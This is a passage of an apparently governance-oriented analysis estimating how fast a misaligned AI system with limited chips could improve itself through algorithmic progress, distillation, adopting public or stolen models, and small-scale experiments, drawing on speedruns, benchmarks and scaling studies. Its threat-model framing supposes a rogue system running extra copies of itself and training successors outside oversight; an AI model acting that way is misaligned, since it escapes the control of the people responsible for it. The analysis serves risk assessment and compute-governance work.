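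*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, takes a more direct approach. For each of several scores on a widely used index, it identifies the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell. The weighted average across the scores is a 60-fold fall per year, and the median is 16-fold. The post's final estimate is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

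As a check, the post compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. On 1,000 H100s, that would cut the training time from more than seven months to about three weeks.

In the comments under the post, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, objected that a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, might explain the high rates. A model that used far more compute than it needed is easy to match with less. The post's author removed both models and still got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold for the median, and Shah accepted that his claim was wrong. But he still considered the method unreliable, because the rates for different scores range from about twofold to 30,000-fold. He also suspected that newer models do better partly because developers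 tune them to benchmarks and because they generate more reasoning before answering.

Despite this, their predictions were similar. The post predicted that within a year, someone would use about 1.9e23 FLOP to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was trained with 3.8e24. Shah predicted it would take about 3e23. A single server would need two to three years for a training run in that range.

An article in Epoch AI's newsletter compares these and other estimates and puts the overall rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, a system should wait for better methods rather than start a very long training run. A Grok 4-sized run, for example, would take 40 years on 1,000 H100s today, but only about five months if the system waited two years and then used the improved methods. Waiting t years and then training takes t + 40/10^t years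 in total. The minimum total is about 2.4 years, reached when the run itself lasts 1/ln 10 years, or about five months. This best run length is the same for any run that would take longer than that today. At sixfold a year, it would be almost seven months.

A single server could use the same strategy in place of the forty-year DeepSeek-V3 run, but only if training at small scale came to need equally little compute and the new model fitted in the server's memory. By the time training finished, a much better model would probably be available to download.

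### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

Once one developer has reached a new level of ability, others know that it is possible, and often how it was done. They can also train their own models on the first model's answers, a method known as distillation. In an early example cited in Epoch's newsletter, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, an older language model, with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute.

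The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Many estimates of how fast training compute requirements are falling have the same problem, because developers seldom disclose how much their models learned from other models. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main analysis for this reason, whereas the MIRI post included them, arguing that anyone trying to catch up will have existing models to learn from. The MIRI figure is therefore the better guide to how little compute a system would need to reproduce an existing ability, but a poor guide to how fast it could develop new ones.

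According to Epoch's newsletter, distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but it doesn't help someone who has only ever trained models with that much compute reach higher levels.

A misaligned system could also distill itself into a smaller model. If the new model were half the size and kept most of the same abilities, the system could run about twice as many copies on the same chips, or leave more of the chips free for experiments. This may be the most useful kind of successor to train on a small cluster, though it would not be more capable than the original.

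### Keeping up with the public frontier

A system could keep getting more capable for years with very little compute by adopting other people's models and methods. For a system built on an ordinary open model, each new release would be an upgrade. A system with stolen frontier weights would gain nothing from new open models at first, but the best of them would probably overtake it after several months, and it could then switch.

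Either way, its progress would depend on people with large clusters continuing to train models and publish the results. It also wouldn't get ahead of anyone this way, since everyone else could download the same models and the leading companies would have better ones. That is some reassurance if the danger is a system outpacing the people trying to contain it, but much less if some level of ability is dangerous in itself, because the system would reach that level a few months after the companies did. To get ahead of the best public models, it would have to discover something that nobody else had published.

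## Can better training methods be found with small experiments?

A system looking for new training methods could only test its ideas on models small enough to train on its own chips. AI companies also start with small tests, because trying every idea at full size would cost too much.

### From small models to large ones

To compare a new training method with an old one, researchers usually train several models of increasing size with each and see how quickly the loss falls as the models grow. The part of the loss that training can remove tends to shrink by the same factor each time compute grows tenfold, so researchers can fit a curve to small runs and extend it to predict the loss of a large one.

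The table gives a made-up example. With the old method, the removable loss falls by 20% for each tenfold increase in compute. The last two rows are predictions.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e18 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 1e19 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.747 |
| 1e20 | 0.640 | 0.608 | 0.620 |
| 1e21 | 0.512 | 0.486 | 0.515 |
| 1e24 | 0.262 | 0.249 | 0.294 |

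Method B does best in the two smallest tests and beats the old method in the third, but its loss falls by only 17% from each test to the next. At 1e24 FLOP it would be 12% worse than the old method. Method A stays 5% better than the old method at every size, which is equivalent to using about 1.7 times as much compute.

On a server with eight H100s, the three tests of one method would take about ten hours. A fourth test at 1e21 would take three to four days, but one at 1e24 would be impractical. A system with one server would therefore have to extrapolate its curve far beyond its tests, and small errors would grow. If Method A's loss fell by 19% instead of 20% each time beyond 1e20, its lead would be gone by 1e24. A company can check such a prediction with runs of intermediate size.

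A good method can also look bad because its settings don't suit the model. One of the most important settings is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In a wider network, each unit adds up more inputs, so the same change to every weight has a bigger effect on the output. When a network is made eight times as wide, its large matrices often need a learning rate about one eighth as high. Rules like this let researchers find good settings on a small model and adjust them for a larger one.

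Some effects don't show up in small models at all. A model with 124 million weights can't finish a programming project however well it was trained, so a test at that size can't show which method would make a larger model better at programming. Researchers have to compare methods by their loss and hope that lower loss predicts better performance on harder tasks.

### Training a small model in 77 seconds

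The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible. Competitors use eight H100s, which is at the low end of the modest compute range.

The NanoGPT speedrun started from code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes in early 2024, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Competitors cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described a submission that took 81.2 seconds, a saving of 0.6 seconds that came after dozens of failed experiments. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, about 35 times as fast as the original code.

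METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, classified the 77 records up to March 2026, when training was 31 times as fast as at the start (METR, 2026). Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by a factor of 3, and new inventions by a factor of 1.6. Many of the changes were simple. One competitor got a 30% speedup mainly by switching to a newly released library for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. A small system could do much of this by reading what others publish and trying it out. But there seem to be fewer easy ideas left to borrow, since only one of the first 20 records was a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

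The early invention was Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Muon evens out each change so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two Chinese models thousands of times larger than the one in the speedrun.

Other gains have held up over smaller increases in size. Karpathy also maintains nanochat, a program for training a small chatbot. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that many of its improvements came from the speedrun. By January 2026, nanochat could train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in three hours on eight H100s, for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019.

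Karpathy then had an AI agent work on nanochat by itself, in a setup he calls autoresearch. The agent repeatedly edits the training code, runs a short test and keeps the changes that help. After about two days on a 12-layer model, it had found around 20 improvements. Karpathy reported that all of them also helped a 24-layer model, and that together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. But *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoresearch mostly searches for better settings, and that standard search programs do this better.

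Doubling the number of layers is a small step compared with the gap between nanochat and a frontier model. Muon is stronger evidence that a small experiment can find something useful at large scale, but METR warns that public records show only the ideas that worked. Confirming Muon's value also required companies with large clusters. A system with one server could have invented Muon without knowing how much it would help a frontier model. This would matter less if the system only trained models that fit its own hardware, because a method would only have to work up to that size.

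### What agents find on the same hardware

In mid-2025, AI agents were still poor at this kind of work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 19 tasks. In each task, an agent was given the code behind a speedrun record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next one. The agents struggled even when they had detailed hints.

A year later, in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked for two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds and mainly allows changes to the optimiser and its settings. The better one set a record of 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for people. This 2% gain took the agents about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, which are H100s with more memory. That is 73 days on an eight-chip server, or 14 hours on 1,000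 chips.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger experiment, with 153 runs across 18 models. Each run had eight H200s and no internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the best human claim had by then fallen to 2,600. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 closed 41% of that gap within 24 hours, compared with 36% for Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 continued for almost nine days and reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. A more capable model could therefore make several times as much progress on the same hardware, although results varied a lot between runs.

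Most of the models had similar ideas, but the best models stood out for how they ran experiments. The same training code gives a slightly different loss depending on the random numbers it starts with, so a single run can be misleading. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average of eight runs beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in 1,000 tries. Weaker models rejected ideas after one run, or blamed an idea for a failure caused by a bug in their own code. Better models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after changing other parts of the program. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together.

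Because of this noise, detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs. As improvements get smaller, this would limit a small cluster long before a large one.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes resembled published ones, which the models may have remembered from their training. Prime Intellect also doubts that methods from such speedruns will necessarily work in real training. This version of the speedrun counts only steps, so an optimiser could do well by doing more computation in each step.

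Further progress on the speedrun is expensive for people too. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each additional 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At $2 per H100-hour, that would rent an eight-chip server for six and a half days.

Agents can make some progress with even less hardware. In *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), agents improved a language model with at most 20 million weights, using one H100 for the tests. For about $35, they closed 24% of the gap in loss between the starting model and GPT-2, which has at least six times as many weights. The agents had some human help, because Ganesan chose the task and wrote the list of strategies for them to try.

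### Faster code and better learning

Training takes less chip time when chips do the same arithmetic faster or when a model learns more from each operation. Chi and colleagues note that faster code eventually reaches the hardware limit described earlier. Better learning methods have no such fixed limit, though good ones may still become harder to find.

Past progress came from both fewer operations and faster execution. METR cites estimates that the number of operations needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a factor of 27 to 41, so faster execution accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 20 in the 700-fold speedup mentioned earlier. Better code can't deliver another gain of that size on the same chips. Faster execution seems to have mattered less in the speedrun itself, where *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* attributes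 most of the gains to a reduction in the number of operations.

Making code faster may help little if people have already worked hard on it. For example, Google DeepMind reports that its AlphaEvolve system cut the training time of Gemini models by roughly 1%. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose programs and automatic tests to select the best. Even a large improvement to one part of a program may have only a small effect on the whole. If a part takes 5% of the running time, making it 25% faster saves 1% overall.

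Anthropic reports a much larger speedup when its models optimise code for training a small language model. It says the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Prime Intellect describes Anthropic's test of AI research as running on ordinary processors without AI chips, so a system would need hardly any compute to practise this kind of work.

The 52-fold speedup is relative to the models' starting code, which left plenty of room for improvement. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI systems could get much better at narrow optimisation tasks without a similar gain in other abilities, including those needed for other kinds of algorithmic research.

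### Rewriting a training algorithm

AI4AI-Bench, a benchmark by Chi and colleagues, tests whether agents can improve how a model learns. Each of its ten research programs trains or modifies a model in a different way. For each program, an agent had four hours and one B300, an NVIDIA chip newer and faster than the H100, to improve the algorithm. It could check its ideas with a quick, approximate test. Chi and colleagues then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a separate test the agent had no access to.

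The original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Six AI systems, most run at several levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts in total and averaged 0.166. The best system, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts (43%), the agent made the program worse.

The scale makes the agents look worse than they are. To get a perfect score on the coding task, for example, a model with 1.5 billion weights would have to solve every problem in a hard programming benchmark, and it may be that no algorithm could achieve this in 12 hours. The original units give a clearer picture for some of the tasks:

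| Task | Measure | Original algorithm | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a coding model | problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on board puzzles | puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% |
| Learning from preferences between answers | instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% |
| Removing weights from a model | perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 |
| Modelling molecules | loss (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 |

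Some of the largest gains would be hard to repeat elsewhere. The agents that solved every puzzle had replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated boards, labelled the best move at each step and trained the model to copy those moves. This method works only for problems a program can already solve. In the weight-removal task, one agent added a round of further training that the original algorithm didn't have, so part of its gain came from more compute. The coding and molecule programs barely improved even in the best of 29 attempts.

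Chi and colleagues could classify the changes in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 changed only things like the length of training or the learning rate, while the other 122 changed how the model learned, for instance by using a different loss or different training data. Those 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made the second kind of change more often, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the changes themselves.

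Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the average score from 0.094 to 0.196, and the share of submissions that changed how the model learned from 8% to 64%. Each attempt needed at most 16 chip-hours, so a server with eight B300s could run 12 attempts a day.

### The compute behind past discoveries

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute earlier discoveries took. Barnett identified 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the models that researchers trained for the original paper. The table converts some of his estimates into time on modest hardware, again assuming 40% of peak speed.

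| Innovation | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 8 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic design of most language models (2017) | 4.0e19 | 3.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention (2022) | 6.2e20 | 2 days | 26 minutes |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, for balancing model size and data (2022) | 1.05e23 | 1 year | 3 days |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory (2024) | 1.6e23 | 18 months | 4.5 days |
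| Multi-token prediction, training on several future tokens at once (2024) | 3.9e23 | almost 4 years | 11 days |

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these did the same calculation more efficiently, so the researchers could check that they worked without training whole models. But some needed a lot of hardware at once, up to the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Many of these methods spread training over large clusters, so a system with one server would have little use for them.

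Barnett estimates that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2's training. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Recent innovations would have been harder to develop on a single server. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 on Barnett's list each used more than 6e22 FLOP, which would take a server at least seven months. Barnett finds that the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none. If this trend continues, the median will reach 1e24 FLOP in 2028, which would take 1,000 H100s about a month.

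A system with 1,000 chips would be in a much stronger position than one with a single server. Barnett's estimates for the 27 innovations that used a significant amount of compute add up to about 1.5e24 FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s six weeks and one server 15 years. Even if counting failed experiments multiplied the total by ten, the 1,000 H100s would need little more than a year.

These figures could be too low, because papers rarely report all their failed runs and later researchers often used more compute to confirm that an idea worked at scale. They could also be too high, since researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to save compute and may have used far more than the discovery required. Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable, although some may bring most of their benefit in large training runs.

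### Research without a score

In the speedruns and AI4AI-Bench, a program can check within hours whether a change has helped. Many research questions have no such test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to judge the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, the other about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for running the model itself and a separate budget for chips.

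The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the human reviewers gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

Both agents used less than half of their thinking budget, so lack of money doesn't explain the failure. They started with hypotheses much like those of the original researchers, then abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A system limited to small experiments would be especially prone to this mistake, because a small test can easily miss a real effect.

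The agents could have noticed some of these problems. A separate copy of the model reviewed their drafts, raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could help train better research agents. But both of the agents' papers were poor, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

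GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. But two questions are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Newer models might also do better. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the human record, and Fable 5 closed more than twice as much.

Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of steadily improving a measurable score. If most of it is this kind of steady improvement, a small system could make progress with research skills that agents already have, as long as its small tests were good predictors of what would work in the models it was trying to train.

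## Do algorithmic gains depend on how much compute is used?

If a method's benefit changes with the amount of compute, small tests are a poor guide to how much it will help at larger scale. And if better algorithms have mainly helped developers who used more compute every year, a system with few chips should gain less from them than the historical record suggests.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of that record. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which a model's loss depends on its size, its training data and its publication date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that compounds to a 22,000-fold gain.

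Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation. They found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and saw no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model as good as a much larger one. They also assumed in their formula that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by the same factor, whether a developer has one chip or thousands.

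### A gain that changes with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They write the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new method needs only C/f(C). For example, if the old method needs 1e20 FLOP and f is 4 at that scale, the new method needs 2.5e19. The improvement is scale-independent if f is 4 at every scale. If f rises to 40 at 1e24 FLOP, the improvement is scale-dependent, and no single number describes its size.

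They began with ablations on a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million weights, removing one feature at a time to see how much worse the model got. A better optimiser gave a gain of 1.67, and a better way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44. Changing how the network keeps its internal signals at a steady size gave 1.87, the largest gain from a single component. Different learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

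The combined gain was smaller than the separate estimates implied. Multiplying all of them, including one for the switch from an older design to the Transformer, gives a predicted gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern network are tuned to work together, so putting one old part into it does more harm than that part did in the older network.

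Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took estimates from other papers: about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, so the 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times larger than the gain they could account for.

### The Transformer's growing lead

Before the Transformer, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each. The removable loss was about

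39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the Transformer.

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, with scaling exponents of 0.093 and 0.067 respectively. Let f(C) be the Transformer's efficiency gain, meaning that it needs only C/f(C) compute to match the loss of an LSTM trained with compute C. Setting the two losses equal gives f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. The gain therefore grows by a factor of about 1.9 with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

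The measured gain grew from 7.9 at a removable loss of 3.4 to 29 at a harder target of 2.5, which an LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other scale-dependent improvement, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to make the model larger. With ten times as much compute, a developer following that rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022, the developer would increase both about threefold. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the two rules do equally well at 1e19 FLOP, but the newer one gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3e22 and about an 18-fold gain at 1e24.

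They then extended these results to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they take as the trend value for notable models in 2023. The leading models used far more compute.

| Improvement | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

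The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent improvements make up 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data, omitted improvements, or errors in the extrapolation.

### Fast progress or none at all

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which model we use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share a design but are trained with increasing amounts of compute. Compared with LSTMs, their gain rises by about 63% a year. If the first model had a gain of 1,000, the models one and two years later would have gains of 1,630 and about 2,660. Compared with ordinary Transformers, all three have a gain of 2, so there is no progress. The gain over LSTMs rises without any new invention because these Transformers improve faster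 with added compute than LSTMs do.

A developer who repeated this design on the same budget every year would measure no progress by either comparison. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate how much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. With growing compute, algorithmic efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 1e18 FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, so a developer who already had Transformers would have seen much slower progress.

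### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The final experiments all ran in three days on eight V100s, chips two generations older than the H100. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating the curves across about five orders of magnitude. The paper estimates a total gain of 3,360, but changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, gives anything from 485 to 35,860. The paper's first version gave 6,930 for the same period. The two scale-dependent improvements account for most of the gain in all these cases, but its size is very uncertain.

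The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change how it grows.

The estimate by Ho and colleagues is far lower. Their statistical model puts the Transformer's gain over other designs at 6.6 for 1e22 FLOP, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 28.2. However, the model assumes loss falls at the same rate with scale for every design, so it would show little scale dependence even if there was a lot.

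The 22,000-fold figure may be wrong. It relies on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If some have both better methods and more compute, the formula can't separate the effects of the two on their models. Researcher Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could lower the estimated yearly rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. There would then be much less progress for scale dependence to explain.

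Several estimates put algorithmic progress at three- to fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading because the estimates measure different things. One of them concerns the falling cost of running models, which the post attributes mostly to distillation.

Other evidence suggests that scale matters more than Gundlach and colleagues found. They treated the gain from mixtures of experts as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 1e22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 1e20 FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues' study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at larger scale, since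 a model needs some successes to learn from, but knows of no experiment that measures this cleanly.

### Sorting methods by scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* divides individual methods into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help a lot at large scale but help little or even do harm at small scale. It classifies the Transformer and mixtures of experts as compute-dependent. Using published results, it estimates gains in training compute of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixtures of experts. The compute-independent methods each gave less than a twofold gain.

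Sanderson, Foley and their colleagues then tested some of these methods on two small models. A value below 1 in the table means the method made training less efficient.

| Change | Paper's label | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (steadier internal signals) | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
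| Both of these plus FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (uses less memory) | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks at fewer earlier tokens) | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two compute-dependent methods stopped doing harm as the model grew, which fits the paper's account but doesn't show that they become useful. The true result may be more favourable, because in the larger model sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified network (3.42 compared with 3.54). By the paper's definition, sparse attention's gain should then be at least 1.

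The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also fell by almost half from the smaller model to the larger one. If that continued, the methods would help very little in a large model. But the larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the researchers stopped training after 50,000 steps, when a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000. The results could reflect how quickly each version learns at first more than how good it eventually becomes.

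The labels also concern training, but inference may matter more to a system with little compute. In its original tests, multi-query attention made one part of text generation 12 times as fast by reducing the data the chip must store and move for each token. A system that runs a large model on a few chips could benefit immediately, even if the method didn't help the small models it trains.

### How small is small?

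Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets gain much more from new algorithms than smaller developers do. They estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold at 1e16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware would bring in ten years under Moore's law.

But the small scales in these experiments are far below modest compute. A server with eight H100s performs 1e16 FLOP in about three seconds. The same server could perform 1.3e22 FLOP, the scale of the 3,360-fold estimate, in about seven weeks, and 1,000 H100s could do it in nine hours. At about 20 tokens per weight, the compute-optimal ratio under the Chinchilla laws, the resulting model would have around 10 billion weights and would fit easily in the server's memory during training. So even a single server is large enough to benefit from the Transformer and most of the other known methods.

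A larger developer gets a bigger gain from the Transformer, but that gain is relative to the LSTM it would otherwise have trained. If both developers use Transformers, they are on the same scaling curve, and the smaller one is behind only because it has less compute, with no additional disadvantage from scale dependence.

### Finding methods that pay off later

Discovering new methods is the greater difficulty. Suppose the old method's removable loss falls by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute. A new method has 10% more removable loss at 1e18 FLOP, but that loss falls by 22% with each tenfold increase. The new method catches up at about 6e21 FLOP, and at 1e26 FLOP it matches the old method run with three times as much compute. A single test at the scale where the two methods match would take three weeks on one server, or four hours on 1,000 chips.

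A careful researcher could notice the new method's promise earlier, because its disadvantage would shrink from 10% at 1e18 FLOP to 7% at 1e19 and 5% at 1e20. One server could run all three tests in less than a day. Gundlach and colleagues likewise detected the Transformer's steeper curve with eight old chips, though they already knew which design scaled better. A system with few chips could find promising methods this way but would often have to guess how much they would eventually help.

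One such guess, about how to divide compute between model size and data, turned out to be wrong. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the 2020 paper's mistaken rule to three causes: its models were small, it didn't count some of their weights, and it used the same warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises, for every model. More careful small experiments might have avoided the last two, but the correction came from a study that used about 1e23 FLOP by Barnett's estimate, which would take one server a year.

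The Transformer, by contrast, was easy to recognise as an improvement. In its original translation tests, a Transformer trained with 3.3e18 FLOP beat an ensemble (several older models whose predictions were combined) that had taken 7.7e19 FLOP to train. One server could repeat that Transformer run in less than 20 minutes. A scale-dependent method can still show a large benefit in small tests, so a small system would miss only the methods that look useless or harmful at first.

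Researchers disagree about how often algorithmic advances require large experiments. Josephson argues that the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 study of compute-equivalent gains, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now come close to the size of the largest runs. Josephson replies that these smaller experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal most scale-dependent effects. If he is right, a system with 1,000 chips could run such experiments, but one with a single server couldn't.

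A small system would also be looking for improvements where many people have already looked. Forethought describes one picture in which each increase in compute opens up a new pool of useful methods, and researchers gradually use up the older pools as the necessary compute becomes affordable. Thousands of researchers can already run experiments at 1e20 FLOP, and far fewer can at 1e25. A very capable AI might still find methods they overlooked. But if this picture is right, many past gains came from newly opened pools, so their size would be weak evidence of how much is left in the old ones.

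Post-training may be less of a problem. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, because the method needs a capable model to start from. A misaligned system with good weights already has one. It could test new kinds of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on a copy of itself, and so study a large model without having to pretrain one.

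### Better data instead of better algorithms

Better training data may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At the newsletter's estimate of tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient, but the two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain that. Neither Gundlach and colleagues nor *Rethinking LLM Advancement* ran experiments on training data, and Ho and colleagues couldn't separate better data from better use of the same data.

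The newsletter favours the argument in Millidge (2025), *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, that most of the gains credited to algorithms come from better data. Developers used to train mainly on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily and add synthetic text, written by other models and aimed at the skills they want. They also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. The newsletter adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by algorithms whose gains depend on scale. Millidge does think algorithms have recently started to contribute more, and gives Muon as an example.

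Patel and Han (2026) tested this by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one publicly known method of building and training a model and one public dataset. They trained models using different combinations of method and dataset, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 one gave 3.7.

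Changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would suggest 44-fold, so the separate gains overstate the total, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. The yearly rate is also only about half of what Ho and colleagues estimated. Patel and Han think one reason is that some improvements, including changes that keep long training runs stable, have little value in models this small.

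A run of 1e19 FLOP takes one server less than an hour, so these results apply directly to modest compute. They suggest that a small developer has gained more from better data than from better methods. Data filtering may help small models most. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best to use all the data.

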